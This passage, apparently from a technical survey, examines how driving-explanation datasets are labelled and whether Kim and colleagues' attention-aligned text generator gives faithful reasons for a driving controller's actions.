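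That seems fair for typical causes, but a driver whose route home goes right would turn there even without the sign, and the spectator would still write the same sentence. The spectator's reason can therefore differ from the driver's.

A network can also learn to copy a human driver's braking by responding to a different cue from the one the driver used. Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019) report in *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* that their driving networks attended too little to pedestrians, because stop lights and intersections were better predictors of what the driver would do. The explanation "because a pedestrian is crossing" could then be correct for the driver's braking but not for the network's.

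Better interviews with drivers could narrow the first gap but not the second. Annotators write their labels before anyone trains the network, and every network trained on the dataset gets the same labels, regardless of what it responds to. Labels describing the causes of a network's behaviour would have to come from interventions on that network, and a retrained version might need new labels.

### Fixed lists, advice and questions

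In other datasets, annotators explain different things than they do in BDD-X. *Toward Driving Scene Understanding* (2018), by Ramanishka, Chen and colleagues at Boston University and the Honda Research Institute, describes the Honda Research Institute Driving Dataset (HDD), which contains 104 hours of driving around San Francisco in 137 sessions. When a driver stops or swerves because of something on the road, the annotator picks the cause from a list instead of writing a sentence. *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020) lists these causes as congestion, a crossing vehicle, a parked vehicle, a pedestrian, a sign and a red light.

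Two annotators labelled each HDD session independently, a third merged their labels, and an in-house expert reviewed the result. On ten sessions, the third annotator and the expert agreed on 98% of the behaviour labels. That is much higher than the agreement on BDD-X, but a short list of labels leaves little room to disagree. The list also includes only causes outside the car, so it has no label for a driver who stops to check a map. Another layer of labels marks the road users the driver was paying attention to. The sensors listed for the car don't include an eye tracker, so annotators had to infer these labels too from watching the drive.

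Kim, Misu and colleagues cut 5,675 clips of about 20 seconds from HDD to make the Honda Research Institute-Advice Dataset (HAD). Their annotators also took the role of a driving instructor, but they wrote what the driver was doing and what the driver should pay attention to, without saying why the driver acted. The researchers turned the action descriptions into commands such as "Go straight and stop at an intersection" and fed both kinds of text to a driving network as advice. A sentence like "there is a pedestrian pushing a stroller through the crosswalk" would read as a reason in BDD-X, but in HAD it is an input to the network, so it doesn't explain why anybody acted.

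BDD-OIA ("object induced actions") leaves out the driver's choice. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, selected 22,924 five-second clips of crowded streets, each with at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles. Mechanical Turk workers marked which of four actions were possible (go forward, stop or slow down, left, right) and ticked reasons from a list of 21. The reasons for left and right, such as a solid line or an obstacle in the lane, explain why the car can't go that way.

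This avoids the first gap, since a claim about what the street permits is not a claim about anyone's motives, but the second gap remains. Xu and colleagues suggest that if a car runs a red light while people are crossing, it must have failed to detect either the pedestrians or the light. But a network can detect both and still drive on, just as policy B could detect the red light without braking for it.

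The labels are also uneven. The most common reason, a green light, occurs 7,805 times and the rarest 150 times. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the labels as often vague or inaccurate and shows an image labelled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing annotations, which left 11,300 images, about half the number of clips that Xu and colleagues had reported.

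Several later datasets explain why an object matters. *DRAMA* (Malla, Choi and colleagues, 2023) covers 17,785 driving scenarios in Tokyo, with questions about the risks and important objects in each. *Rank2Tell* (Sachdeva, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) ranks objects by importance and explains the ranking in text. A statement such as "This cyclist matters because he may swerve into our lane" can be true whatever the driver did. It is useful to a driving network, but it explains an action only if the cyclist affected that action.

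Question-and-answer datasets split the explanation into many small steps. DriveLM annotates the recorded drives of nuScenes with questions and answers about objects, situations and what the car should do, according to *Explanation for Trajectory Planning using Multi-modal Large Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2024). LingoQA, from the British self-driving company Wayve, contains questions and answers about short driving videos. A model can learn from such data to answer "why is the car slowing?" correctly about a recording of a human driver, without controlling any car.

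### Asking the driver

Drivers know things that a dashcam doesn't show, such as their destination. Wayve drew on this knowledge for LINGO-1, a model that comments on driving, by recording drivers talking through what they were doing as they drove. Another advantage of live commentary over BDD-X is that drivers speak before they know how the scene will end.

The SAX (Sense-Assess-eXplain) dataset contains 9.5 hours of driving in London with the driver's live commentary. According to *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023), the labels for its 491 short sequences are based on this commentary and on the annotators' own judgment. The annotators' vocabulary had only 34 words, compared with 1,668 in the BDD-X training justifications. Converting the commentary into labels must have removed much of what was particular to each remark, and the published labels don't show which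 parts came from the driver and which from the annotator.

*NARRATE* (2026), an Australian dataset, contains two accounts from the same driver, one given during the drive and the other in an interview afterwards, in which the driver watches the video. Where they differ, the later account may include details the driver had no time to mention while driving, or reasons the driver inferred from the video, much as a spectator would.

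Either account may be wrong, given Nisbett and Wilson's evidence that people often guess at the causes of their own behaviour. Eye tracking provides a check that doesn't rely on anyone's words. The DR(eye)VE dataset, which *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes as 555,000 frames from eight drivers, was made for studying where drivers look. If a driver says he braked for a cyclist he never looked at, the explanation is doubtful. If he did look at the cyclist, that is weaker evidence that the explanation is right, because drivers look at many things that don't change what they do.

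| Dataset | Size | Who supplied the reasons | What they had to go on | What they explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-X | 6,984 videos, over 77 hours | Crowd workers | The whole video, with rewinding | What the driver did |
| HDD | 104 hours | Hired annotators | Recorded sessions | Why the driver stopped or swerved |
| HAD | 5,675 clips, over 32 hours | Annotators | A 20-second clip | Nothing: they wrote actions and things to watch |
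| BDD-OIA | 22,924 clips | Crowd workers | A 5-second clip | Which actions were possible |
| DRAMA | 17,785 scenarios | Annotators | Recorded street scenes | Risks and important objects |
| SAX | 9.5 hours, 491 sequences | Annotators and driver | The recording and the driver's live commentary | What the driver did |

### Reasons written by language models

Careful human labelling takes a lot of time. *CASCADE* (2026) records every road user and object in the chain of causes behind the car's behaviour, and what each one did over time. Experts spent between half an hour and two hours on each 20-second clip, or roughly 1,000 to 4,100 hours for all 2,066 clips. According to *CASCADE*, most reasoning data now comes from machines because human labelling doesn't scale.

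NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) probably describes the most elaborate published method for producing machine labels. It introduces a vision-language-action model and the text used to train it, the Chain of Causation dataset. *NARRATE* gives the dataset's size as 700,000. NVIDIA's researchers criticised earlier reasoning data because some of it was vague ("the ego vehicle should be cautious"), some cited irrelevant facts such as sunny weather, and some cited events that hadn't happened yet when the car acted. They call this last fault "causal confusion", a phrase De Haan and colleagues used for a different problem, in which a policy learns to respond to the wrong cue.

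Their remedy is to split each eight-second sample at the moment of decision. For most reactions, that moment is half a second before the car starts to change its behaviour. A human annotator then works in two stages:

1. From the two seconds before the split, the annotator lists the things that could affect the decision, such as a pedestrian, the state of a traffic light or a narrowing road.
2. With the next six seconds in view as well, the annotator picks the first decision the driver made from a fixed list, such as "yield" or "lane change", and writes a sentence that links it to causes from stage 1.

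A second annotator checks each label, and auditors recheck 10 to 20% of them. If nothing from stage 1 explains the decision, annotators can mark the cause as unobserved. BDD-X required a reason for every action and had no such option.

When several causes are present, the quality rules also require annotators to prefer the immediate cause, such as a stopped car ahead, over a background condition, such as a red light when the car isn't first in the queue. In the earlier example of a car approaching a red light behind another braking car, the reason under NVIDIA's rule is the car ahead. Foutter and colleagues' labelling rules put red signals first, so the reason is the light. Two models could learn to drive identically from the same recording but give different reasons, purely because their labelling guides differ.

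Humans verify only about 10% of the data. For the rest, software finds the moments when the car's motion changes, and a general vision-language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the labels from the video, the car's trajectory and a list of its movements. Its instructions are to look for causes in the first two seconds and to determine the decision from the next six and the trajectory. The model then ranks the causes and keeps those that directly influenced the driver, although as an observer it can only infer that influence.

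NVIDIA's researchers also used GPT-5 to evaluate the labels, by having it answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 samples. They report that it agreed 92% of the time with human evaluators, who had also watched the drives rather than driven them, and that the structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones for causal relationships. The comparison somewhat favours the structured labels, because the questions are about the decision and causes that every structured label must contain.

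### Can labels written with hindsight teach more than rationalisation?

*dVLM-AD* (2025) presents another driving model that writes its reasoning before its trajectory, and its training labels involve more hindsight. The model that wrote the labels received camera images, the car's recent motion, a navigation command and the points the car was about to drive through. According to the supplement, GPT-4.1 wrote about 53,000 of them, although the captions above the printed prompts name Claude Sonnet 3.7.

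The prompt calls these future points the "teacher". The annotating model has to work out from them whether the car speeds up, slows down or turns, and must follow them if the navigation command conflicts with them. It then writes a paragraph about how the objects in view will affect the car. The prompt bans words such as "trajectory" or "ground truth" and recommends phrases like "the ego car is expected" ("ego" means the car itself), so the paragraph reads like a forecast by someone who doesn't know the outcome.

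Suppose a driver slows down because a passenger has asked to be let out, and a van happens to be parked 20 metres ahead. The annotating model is told that the car slows and has to name the visible objects that influence it. The van is an obvious choice, and the prompt offers no way to answer that the cause isn't visible, so the label will probably be a rationalisation that gives the van as the cause, worded as a prediction.

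Hindsight does have a legitimate use, however. Let $o$ be what the policy receives, $a$ the driver's action and $z$ the text of the label. If the annotator sees only $o$ and doesn't know the action, then the text can't carry any information about the action beyond what $o$ already contains:

$$p(a\mid o,z)=p(a\mid o)$$

A network that fitted such data perfectly would have no use for its own text when choosing an action. (A real network might still benefit, because writing things down can help it process the scene.) If the annotator does know the action, the text depends on it, and Bayes' rule gives

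$$p(a\mid o,z)=\frac{p(z\mid o,a)\,p(a\mid o)}{\sum_{a'}p(z\mid o,a')\,p(a'\mid o)}$$

Suppose a light turns amber as the car approaches, and half of drivers brake while half continue. From the image alone, the chance of braking is 0.5. With hindsight, the annotator writes "stop for the light" for the drivers who braked and "too close to stop, continue" for the others. Given the text, the chance of braking is 1 or 0. Training on these labels encourages a model to state one option and then carry it out, so its text can become a mediator. NVIDIA's researchers are describing this use of hindsight when they say that the future video resolves which of several possible decisions the driver made.

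But this argument covers only the part of the text that states the decision. Split the label into a decision $d$ ("stop") and a reason $r$ ("because of the van"). If the annotator picks $r$ only to suit the scene and the decision, then

$$p(a\mid o,d,r)=p(a\mid o,d)$$

and the reason adds nothing to the decision. Training would encourage the network to rely on "stop" and to ignore "because of the van". A tester who replaced the whole sentence with "the road is clear, continue" might see the car drive on and conclude that the reasoning controls the driving, when only the decision does. The tester would have to change the reason and leave the decision alone.

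NVIDIA's researchers partly address the hindsight objection by using the future only to determine what the driver decided and requiring every cause to come from the two seconds before the decision. This stops a label from citing a pedestrian who hasn't appeared yet, which would teach the model to mention things it can't see. The two-second window also matches the network's own input, but it excludes some of the driver's real causes, such as a warning sign passed ten seconds earlier. The parked van was already visible, though, so the rule would still allow a label to cite it. The safeguard is stronger for the human annotators, who have to list possible causes before they label the decision. The machine labels rely on a model following its prompt even though its inputs include the outcome.

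They also reply that labels don't have to be perfect, because causes in complex traffic are ambiguous, human labels are noisy too, and it isn't clear that full agreement is a sensible target. They say the main value of the machine labels is large-scale training that helps the model drive well in varied situations, and they rely on later training stages to improve the reasoning. This is a reasonable defence of using the labels to improve driving. It doesn't settle whether the model's explanations are faithful, because a label can improve the driving without teaching the model to report why it acts.

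The reason in a label could add information if it specified something the decision leaves open. For example, the decision "stop" covers both stopping behind a cyclist and stopping at the line for a red light. If the cyclist and the light are both in view, and the annotator knows where the car stopped, the network can learn from "because of the cyclist" which stopping point to plan for.

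## Tying the text to the controller's attention

Kim and colleagues could train their text generator only on sentences written by spectators. To make the text depend on the controller, they tied the generator to the controller's attention map. They reasoned that if the generator used the same parts of the image as the controller, it should write about whatever the controller responded to. They compared two versions of this approach with a generator that could attend to any part of the image.

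### How the controller weights the image

The system stacks the four latest camera frames into one input, and five convolutional layers turn the stack into the 12-by-20 grid of image features. Networks of this kind often include pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Kim and colleagues left them out because pooling discards information about where things are. Each cell corresponds to a patch of the shrunken image about eight pixels square, although its 64 numbers also depend on some of the surrounding image.

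At each time step $t$, a small network takes the whole grid and the previous state of the controller's LSTM, and gives every cell a score $e_{t,i}$. A softmax turns the scores into the attention weights:

$$\alpha^c_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(e_{t,i})}{\sum_{j=1}^{240}\exp(e_{t,j})}$$

The superscript $c$ stands for the controller. The LSTM takes the weighted sum of the cells, $y^c_t$, as input. Further layers compute the acceleration and the change of course from $y^c_t$ and the LSTM's state. The training targets come from the recorded car's sensors. Acceleration is the rate of change of the car's speed, and change of course is the difference between the car's current heading and a slowly moving average of its heading.

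The full training loss is the sum of the squared driving errors, $E$, plus a term for the attention map:

$$\mathcal{L}_c=E+\lambda_c\sum_t H(\alpha^c_t),\qquad H(\alpha)=-\sum_i\alpha_i\ln\alpha_i$$

$H$ is the entropy of the attention map, which measures how spread out the weights are. It is zero if one cell has all the weight, and reaches its maximum, $\ln 240\approx 5.5$, if all 240 cells have equal weight. Training minimises the loss, so a larger $\lambda_c$ produces sparser maps, with a few bright patches and little elsewhere. At $\lambda_c=100$, reducing the entropy by 0.1 lowers the loss as much as reducing the squared driving error by 10 units. Kim and colleagues wanted sparse maps because people find them easier to interpret.

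The controller also receives navigation information and measurements of the car's motion, which may matter a great deal but don't appear on the attention map. An attention controller's average acceleration error was 6.87 m/s² with a single frame, and 2.29 m/s² with four frames, the motion measurements and the navigation information. The comparison changed the frames and the other inputs together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The map's weights always sum to one, so even if the controller behaved like policy C, which mostly continues its own deceleration, the map would still have weight somewhere on the image.

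### How the generator writes a sentence

Kim and colleagues trained the controller first, then froze its parameters while they trained the generator. The text is therefore a readout that cannot change the driving.

The generator works on a whole annotated interval of video, which in BDD-X lasts about ten seconds on average. For every frame it has a weighted sum of image features, $y_t$, to which the system attaches the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. A separate set of weights, $\beta$, then determines how much each frame contributes to each word:

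$$z_k=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta_{k,t}\,y_t,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta_{k,t}=1$$

Here $k$ counts words and $T$ is the number of frames. For the word "red", for instance, the generator could put most of the weight on the frames in which the signal is easiest to make out. An LSTM receives $z_k$ along with the previous word and predicts the next one. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_c+\mathcal{L}_a-\sum_k\log p(o_k\mid o_{k-1},h_k,z_k)$$

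where $o_k$ is the $k$-th word of the human sentence and $h_k$ is the LSTM's state. The last term is small when the generator gives high probability to the words the annotator wrote. $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the alignment penalty, which only one of the three versions uses. With the controller frozen, $\mathcal{L}_c$ is a constant and has no effect on the generator.

Because the generator uses the whole interval, it has some of the annotators' hindsight. The controller has to choose its acceleration at each moment from the frames up to then, while the generator can use frames from several seconds later.

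The generator also writes the description and the justification as one sequence, separated by a marker. When it reaches "because", it has already produced "the car slows down", and it can complete the sentence with a common reason for slowing down. The scores of the borrowed justifications in BDD-X suggest that a generator can easily do fairly well this way.

### Strong alignment, weak alignment and no alignment

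Under strong alignment, the generator receives the controller's weighted sums $y^c_t$ and has no spatial attention of its own. A region with almost no weight in the controller's map contributes almost nothing to these sums.

Under weak alignment, the generator computes its own map $\alpha^j$ over the same grid ($j$ for "justifier"), and training penalises it for differing from the controller's map. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another:

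$$\mathcal{L}_a=\lambda_a\sum_t\sum_i\alpha^c_{t,i}\,\ln\frac{\alpha^c_{t,i}}{\alpha^j_{t,i}}$$

The rationalisation model also has its own map over the controller's image features, but no penalty.

To see how the penalty works, suppose the image has just three regions: a traffic light, the car ahead and the pavement. The controller's weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the generator's weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so that it draws mainly on the pavement, the divergence is

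$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.2}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.2}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.6}\approx 0.88+0-0.18=0.70$$

If the generator's weights are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, it is

$$0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.6}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.25}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.15}\approx 0.108-0.045-0.041\approx 0.02$$

Kim and colleagues set $\lambda_a$ to 10, so these maps would add 7.0 and 0.2 to the loss for a single frame. A ten-word sentence adds $10\ln 2\approx 6.9$ if the generator gives every correct word a probability of one half. As the formulas stand, a badly placed map in one frame adds about as much to the loss as that whole sentence, which puts strong pressure on the generator to keep its attention close to the controller's.

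The penalty isn't symmetrical, however. Suppose the controller gives the pavement a weight of 0.31 and the generator gives it 0.01, with the difference going to the traffic light. The divergence is about 0.82. If the two maps are swapped, so that the generator gives the pavement 0.31 and the controller gives it 0.01, the divergence is only about 0.32. The penalty is therefore larger when the generator leaves out something the controller weighted than when it adds something the controller didn't, although the two mistakes seem about equally bad for a faithful explanation.

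Some information also bypasses the attention map. According to the paper's supplement, the LSTM's starting state is computed from an unweighted average of all the cells in the first frame, so every part of that frame can influence the text, even under strong alignment.

The bigger limitation is that alignment constrains the generator's image features but not its words. Kim and colleagues write that if a controller accelerates because it detects a green light, the justification "must mention this evidence". The loss does not require this, because training rewards all three versions for reproducing the annotator's words. The method also assumes that regions with high weight affected the action. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some may not have. *Explainable and Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles*, a Berkeley dissertation that covers the system, describes some of the attended regions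 in the earlier visual-explanation work as spurious.

### Scores and their cost

Kim and colleagues tested the generators on held-out videos. The last three columns of the table give CIDEr-D scores for the justifications, where a higher score means more overlap with the human sentences. The other columns give the average errors of the controller attached to each generator.

| Entropy weight $\lambda_c$ | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Course error (degrees) | Rationalisation | Strong alignment | Weak alignment |
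|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 6.06 | 61.99 | 62.24 | 64.19 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 6.10 | – | 63.36 | 68.56 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 6.17 | – | 66.09 | 69.52 |
| 1000 | 5.02 | 6.94 | – | – | – |

All six aligned models scored higher than the rationalisation model, and the best led it by 7.53 points. But Kim and colleagues reported the rationalisation model only with the controller trained without the entropy term. With that controller, strong alignment scored 0.25 points higher than rationalisation, and weak alignment 2.20 points higher. The other 5.33 points of the best model's lead appear only with a sparser controller.

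The rationalisation model might also have improved with a sparser controller. It uses the controller's image features and predicted actions, though not its attention map, and both change when the controller is retrained with a different $\lambda_c$. Without a rationalisation score at $\lambda_c=100$, we can't tell how much of the 7.53 points comes from alignment. The paper's table also gives only one score per setting, with no estimate of variation between training runs, so even the 2.20 points could be partly due to chance.

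The other two text scores differed less. BLEU-4 rose from 6.5 for the rationalisation model to 7.3 for the best weakly aligned model, and METEOR rose from 12.04 to 12.24. For descriptions, most of the aligned models had higher CIDEr-D scores than the rationalisation model, but one of the strongly aligned models scored slightly lower (203.6 against 205.0).

Another comparison in the same results shows a larger gain. Kim and colleagues also trained S2VT, a general video-captioning network, on their image features. With spatial and temporal attention added, it resembled the rationalisation model but had no information about the controller's actions. It scored 52.74, and the rationalisation model scored 9.25 points higher. The two networks may differ in other ways, but giving the generator the car's actions seems to have helped more than giving it the controller's attention. That would fit the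 human data, in which the action alone is a good predictor of the reason.

The best text scores came with less accurate driving. Raising $\lambda_c$ from 0 to 100 increased the acceleration error by 17%, and at 1000 the error more than doubled. Kim and colleagues call the loss slight, which is fair for the change of course and for $\lambda_c=10$, but not for acceleration at 1000. They also note the tension between interpretable maps and accurate control. Sentences generated for the sparser controller can't be assumed to explain the more accurate one, because the two are different policies and may respond to different things.

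### What human judges thought

Kim and colleagues then chose 250 video intervals at random and had three people rate each generated text from 1 (correct and specific) to 4 (major error). A text passed if at least two of the three gave it a 1 or a 2. The judges rated justifications and descriptions in separate experiments, so an accurate description couldn't improve the rating of a poor justification.

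| Model | Justifications that passed | Number out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak alignment ($\lambda_c=100$) | 66.0% | 165 |
| Rationalisation ($\lambda_c=0$) | 64.0% | 160 |
| Strong alignment ($\lambda_c=100$) | 62.4% | 156 |

Kim and colleagues took this as support for their automatic scores, since weak alignment came first in both. However, its lead over the rationalisation model is five intervals. For a pass rate near 65% on 250 intervals, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is

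$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times 0.35}{250}}\approx 0.03$$

or 3 percentage points, and the lead is only 2.

The judges rated all three models on the same intervals, so a fairer test of the weakly aligned model against the rationalisation model counts only the intervals where one passed and the other failed. In the most favourable case for weak alignment, there were exactly five of these and the weakly aligned model passed all five. If the two models were equally good, each of the five would be like a coin toss, and five tosses all come out the same way one time in sixteen, which is too often to meet the usual threshold of one in twenty. The rationalisation model surely passed some intervals that the weakly aligned one failed, which makes the evidence weaker still.

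Strong alignment came last, even though it ties the text most tightly to the controller. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may put weight on places where something important could be, such as a corner that might have a stop sign, and that this makes the generator's explanations worse. If they are right, a faithful explanation would sometimes be "because there might have been a stop sign", and a judge looking at a corner with no sign might well mark it wrong. However, the strongly aligned model was only four intervals behind the rationalisation model, so the difference may be due to chance.

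### The car that the rationalisation model missed

Kim and colleagues' best illustration of alignment is a clip in which the car slows down behind another vehicle. The controller's map had weight on the vehicle ahead. Kim and colleagues printed the human sentence beside the three generated ones:

- Human: "in preparation of a turn"
- Weak alignment: "because the car in front is moving slowly"
- Strong alignment: "because the car in front has stopped"
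- Rationalisation: "because it's turning to the right"

According to the paper, the rationalisation model did not attend to the vehicle ahead, while the aligned models mentioned it because the controller did attend to it. Alignment is supposed to work this way, and in this case its effect is visible in the generated text.

But the person who watched the clip gave the turn as the reason, as the rationalisation model did. If the standard is agreement with the annotator, the rationalisation model had the better answer. Matching exact words would not reveal this, because both aligned sentences share the word "in" with the human one, and the rationalisation shares no word unless the score counts "turning" as a form of "turn". The example is meant to show the value of following the controller, but it also shows that text that follows the controller can move away from the annotator's reason.

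It isn't clear which sentence was right about the controller, either. Nobody removed the vehicle from the frames to check whether the controller would still have slowed down. The controller also receives navigation information, so an upcoming right turn could have caused it to slow without showing up on the attention map. Kim and colleagues' rationalisation model receives the controller's predicted change of course, which may be why it mentioned the turn. If so, it drew on the controller's own output and could have been the most faithful of the three models.

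### What a closer match to spectators can show

Kim and colleagues conclude that grounding the text in the controller's internal state helps it match the explanations that human onlookers give, which they call "a good sign". Their claim is modest and the scores point that way, but it is unclear what the match is a sign of.

Under strong alignment, the generator had to follow the controller's attention weights, yet it did at least as well on CIDEr-D as one that could choose its own regions. If the weights had been scattered at random, this constraint should have made its sentences worse, so the regions the controller weighted probably contain much of what a spectator would mention. A controller that had learned to respond to the same things as people would produce such an attention map.

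The scores could have risen only because the controller's map is a useful hint about which parts of a street matter. The controller had learned from roughly two million frames of driving, while the generator had only about 21,000 sentences to learn from. The map of any competent driving network might help just as much. Aligning the generator with another controller's map, or with a record of where human drivers look, would test this. If the scores rose by the same amount, the gain would not depend on this controller's reasons.

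The main difficulty is that the scores measure how close the text is to a spectator's reason. Policy B, for example, responds to the brake lights ahead, while the annotator cites the red light. If alignment works perfectly and the generator writes "because the car in front is braking", the text becomes more faithful but its score goes down. A higher score is evidence of a more faithful text only if the controller responds to the things spectators cite, and whether it does is what a passenger or an engineer would want to learn from the explanation.

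The reference sentences explain the actions of the human driver, not the controller, which never drove the car in these videos. The controller's average acceleration error, 2.29 m/s² at best, is about as large as the braking in an ordinary stop, so its predicted action must sometimes have differed considerably from the driver's. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian and the controller predicts a steady speed, a faithful text would explain the controller's prediction. But training rewards the generator for writing the reference explanation, "because a pedestrian is crossing". Human judges accepted over 90% of the generated descriptions, which suggests that the generator learned to describe the recorded drive even where the controller would have done something else.

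Four of the five people behind the 2018 system later published a concrete example of the same problem. In *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020) compared several generators on the BDD-X justifications. A captioning network that took no account of vehicle control scored 70.1 on CIDEr-D, compared with 69.5 for the best weakly aligned model from 2018. A network with no connection to any controller can therefore match the aligned model's score. This doesn't show that alignment is useless, because the captioning network used a transformer, a newer design than the LSTM, and that may explain its score. The paper also describes the 2018 system's texts as rather "shallow", because they tend to report common objects and leave out rarer ones that may matter more, such as construction cones.

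Changing only how a model generates language can greatly improve its explanation scores. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* reports an explanation model that predicts parts of speech and penalises certain special tokens. On BDD-X, its BLEU score for explanations was 7.7 times that of an existing state-of-the-art model. A ratio this large probably means that the existing model scored very low in that test. Predicting parts of speech and penalising tokens also give the generator no new information about why a controller acted.

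A more direct test would keep the video the same and change the controller. Kim and colleagues already had most of what they needed for this, because they had trained four controllers that differed in their attention maps and in how accurately they predicted human driving. They could have found moments where two controllers responded to different things, confirmed the difference by editing the frames, and checked whether the aligned text differed accordingly. Instead they compared average scores, which can change without showing whether the text depends on what the controller responds to.

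In *A Survey of Explainable AI*, Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a faulty car that stops whenever it rains, while a separate explanation model gives a red light as the reason because users prefer that answer. They warn that explainers that observe another network from outside need rigorous testing before anyone trusts them. They later praise the 2018 system for explaining why a part of the image mattered as well as which part. But its generator also observes the controller from outside, since Kim and colleagues trained it on a frozen controller.

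If the 2018 system had such a controller, alignment would probably not expose the fault. Suppose the stops in rainy training videos happen at red lights, and the controller puts its attention weight on patches of wet road. Alignment would draw the generator's attention map to the wet road too, but the annotators would still have written "because the light is red". The generator would learn to write that whenever it received wet-road features and a prediction of braking, and it would get full marks for matching the annotators. The fault would show up on an empty road in the rain, where the controller would stop but the human driver kept going. BDD-X has no reference sentence for a stop the driver never made, so no overlap score could show whether the generator had given the right reason.

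## Whether attention shows what caused the action

Aligning text with a controller's attention map produces faithful explanations only if three premises hold:

1. A region of the image with no attention weight cannot affect the action.
2. A region with attention weight does affect it.
3. Text generated from the regions that affect the action names the cause.

Kim and colleagues assert that areas outside the attended region "cannot" have a causal effect on the output, but say only that areas inside it have a potential effect. They don't argue separately that the text will name the right cause, although alignment requires this too.

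### What gets past the attention map

A softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so it never removes a cell entirely from the controller's weighted sum, and many small weights can add up. A cell's contribution also depends on how large its features are, which the heat map doesn't show.

An object can also influence the action through cells other than its own, because each cell's features include information from the surrounding image. Kim and colleagues took their five convolutional layers from Bojarski and colleagues' steering network. With that network's filter sizes and strides, one cell can draw on a 61-by-61-pixel window, about a quarter of the shrunken frame, but the heat map shows that cell as a much smaller square. A bright patch on the car ahead could therefore be due to the traffic light above it.

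Unattended regions can also affect the attention weights. The network that sets the weights takes the whole grid as input, so a pedestrian at the kerb could get almost no weight and still cause the controller to put more weight on the road ahead. If the controller then slowed down, the map would highlight the road and not the pedestrian.

The controller's LSTM state carries information from earlier frames, so a warning sign that had a high attention weight two seconds ago can still affect the braking after it has left the picture. Speed and navigation inputs bypass the attention map.

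A region's low attention weight is therefore weak evidence that it had no effect on the action, especially if its weight was higher a moment earlier or a nearby region has a higher weight.

### Masking the attended regions

A year before the textual system, Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested whether attended regions affect the output of a driving network that controlled only steering. They expected some of its attention to be spurious, because an attention network has to pick out every place that might matter before the rest of the network can determine what is there. For example, it attends to bushes in parts of the image where road signs often appear.

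Their remedy, causal filtering, works as follows:

1. Enlarge the attention map to the size of the image and smooth it.
2. Scatter 500 random points over the map and across successive frames, with more points where the weight is higher.
3. Group the points into clusters, or "blobs", with an algorithm that looks for dense patches and discards isolated points.
4. Draw the smallest convex outline around each blob in each frame.
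5. Set every pixel inside one outline to zero, run the network again and measure how much worse its prediction gets.
6. Keep the blobs that matter, remove the rest from the map, and show the user what remains.

On two sets of driving videos, 62% and 58% of the attention blobs were spurious. Kim and colleagues later summarised this as a reduction of about 60% in "hot" attention pixels, but Kim and Canny had counted blobs. Blobs differ in size, so the share of pixels removed could be quite different.

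This is strong evidence that a high attention weight doesn't guarantee an effect. Kim and colleagues left filtering for future work, so in 2018 they aligned their text with unfiltered attention maps. The 2018 controller had a different output and form of attention, so its share of spurious blobs may have differed from 60%.

The filter can remove false causes, but it tests only regions that already have attention, so it can't find causes that the attention missed. It also masks one blob at a time. If a scene contains both a red light and brake lights, and either is enough to make the policy brake, masking one won't change the output, so the filter would discard both. The mask is a black patch, unlike anything in the training videos, so the network may react to the patch itself.

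It is also somewhat unclear what the filter measures. Kim and Canny's introduction describes setting attention weights to zero, but their method section describes setting pixels to zero. Masking pixels changes the features of nearby cells and lets the network compute new attention weights, so the two procedures can give different results. The filter in the method section also measures lost prediction accuracy, which isn't the same as a change in the output. Suppose the human steered 2 degrees to the left, while the network steered 5 degrees to the left because of a shadow. If masking the shadow brings the network to 2 degrees, its output has changed by 3 degrees but its accuracy has improved. A filter that kept only regions whose masking reduced accuracy would discard the shadow, even though the shadow caused the error and an engineer would want to know about it.

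### One region, several possible reasons

Even if a region affected the action, an explanation has to include what about the region mattered. A policy might slow down at a traffic light because the light is red, or because any traffic light means a junction is near. The attention map would be the same in both cases, but the explanation "because the light is red" would be faithful only in the first.

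In Kim and colleagues' example of the slowing car, one aligned generator wrote that the vehicle ahead was moving slowly and the other that it had stopped. The location of the controller's attention can't show which explanation was right.

Sharing the controller's weighted features, as strong alignment does, doesn't solve this either. Suppose the weighted sum $y$ contains one number for the glow of brake lights, $y_1$, and another for the redness of a signal, $y_2$. The controller might compute its acceleration as

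$$\hat a=-2y_1$$

while the generator writes "because the light is red" whenever $y_2$ is high. Both use the same $y$, but the sentence depends on a number that has no effect on the braking.

Attention weights also have no sign. A car might slow down behind a lorry while a green light makes it slow down less. The light affects the action and may get a high weight, but it is a reason against slowing down.

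### The dispute over attention in language processing

Researchers who work with text have also debated whether attention weights explain a network's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that classify documents, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of these networks processed the text with a bidirectional LSTM and then computed an attention weight for each word.

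Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which is how sensitive the output was to a small change in the word, and the other was how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts.

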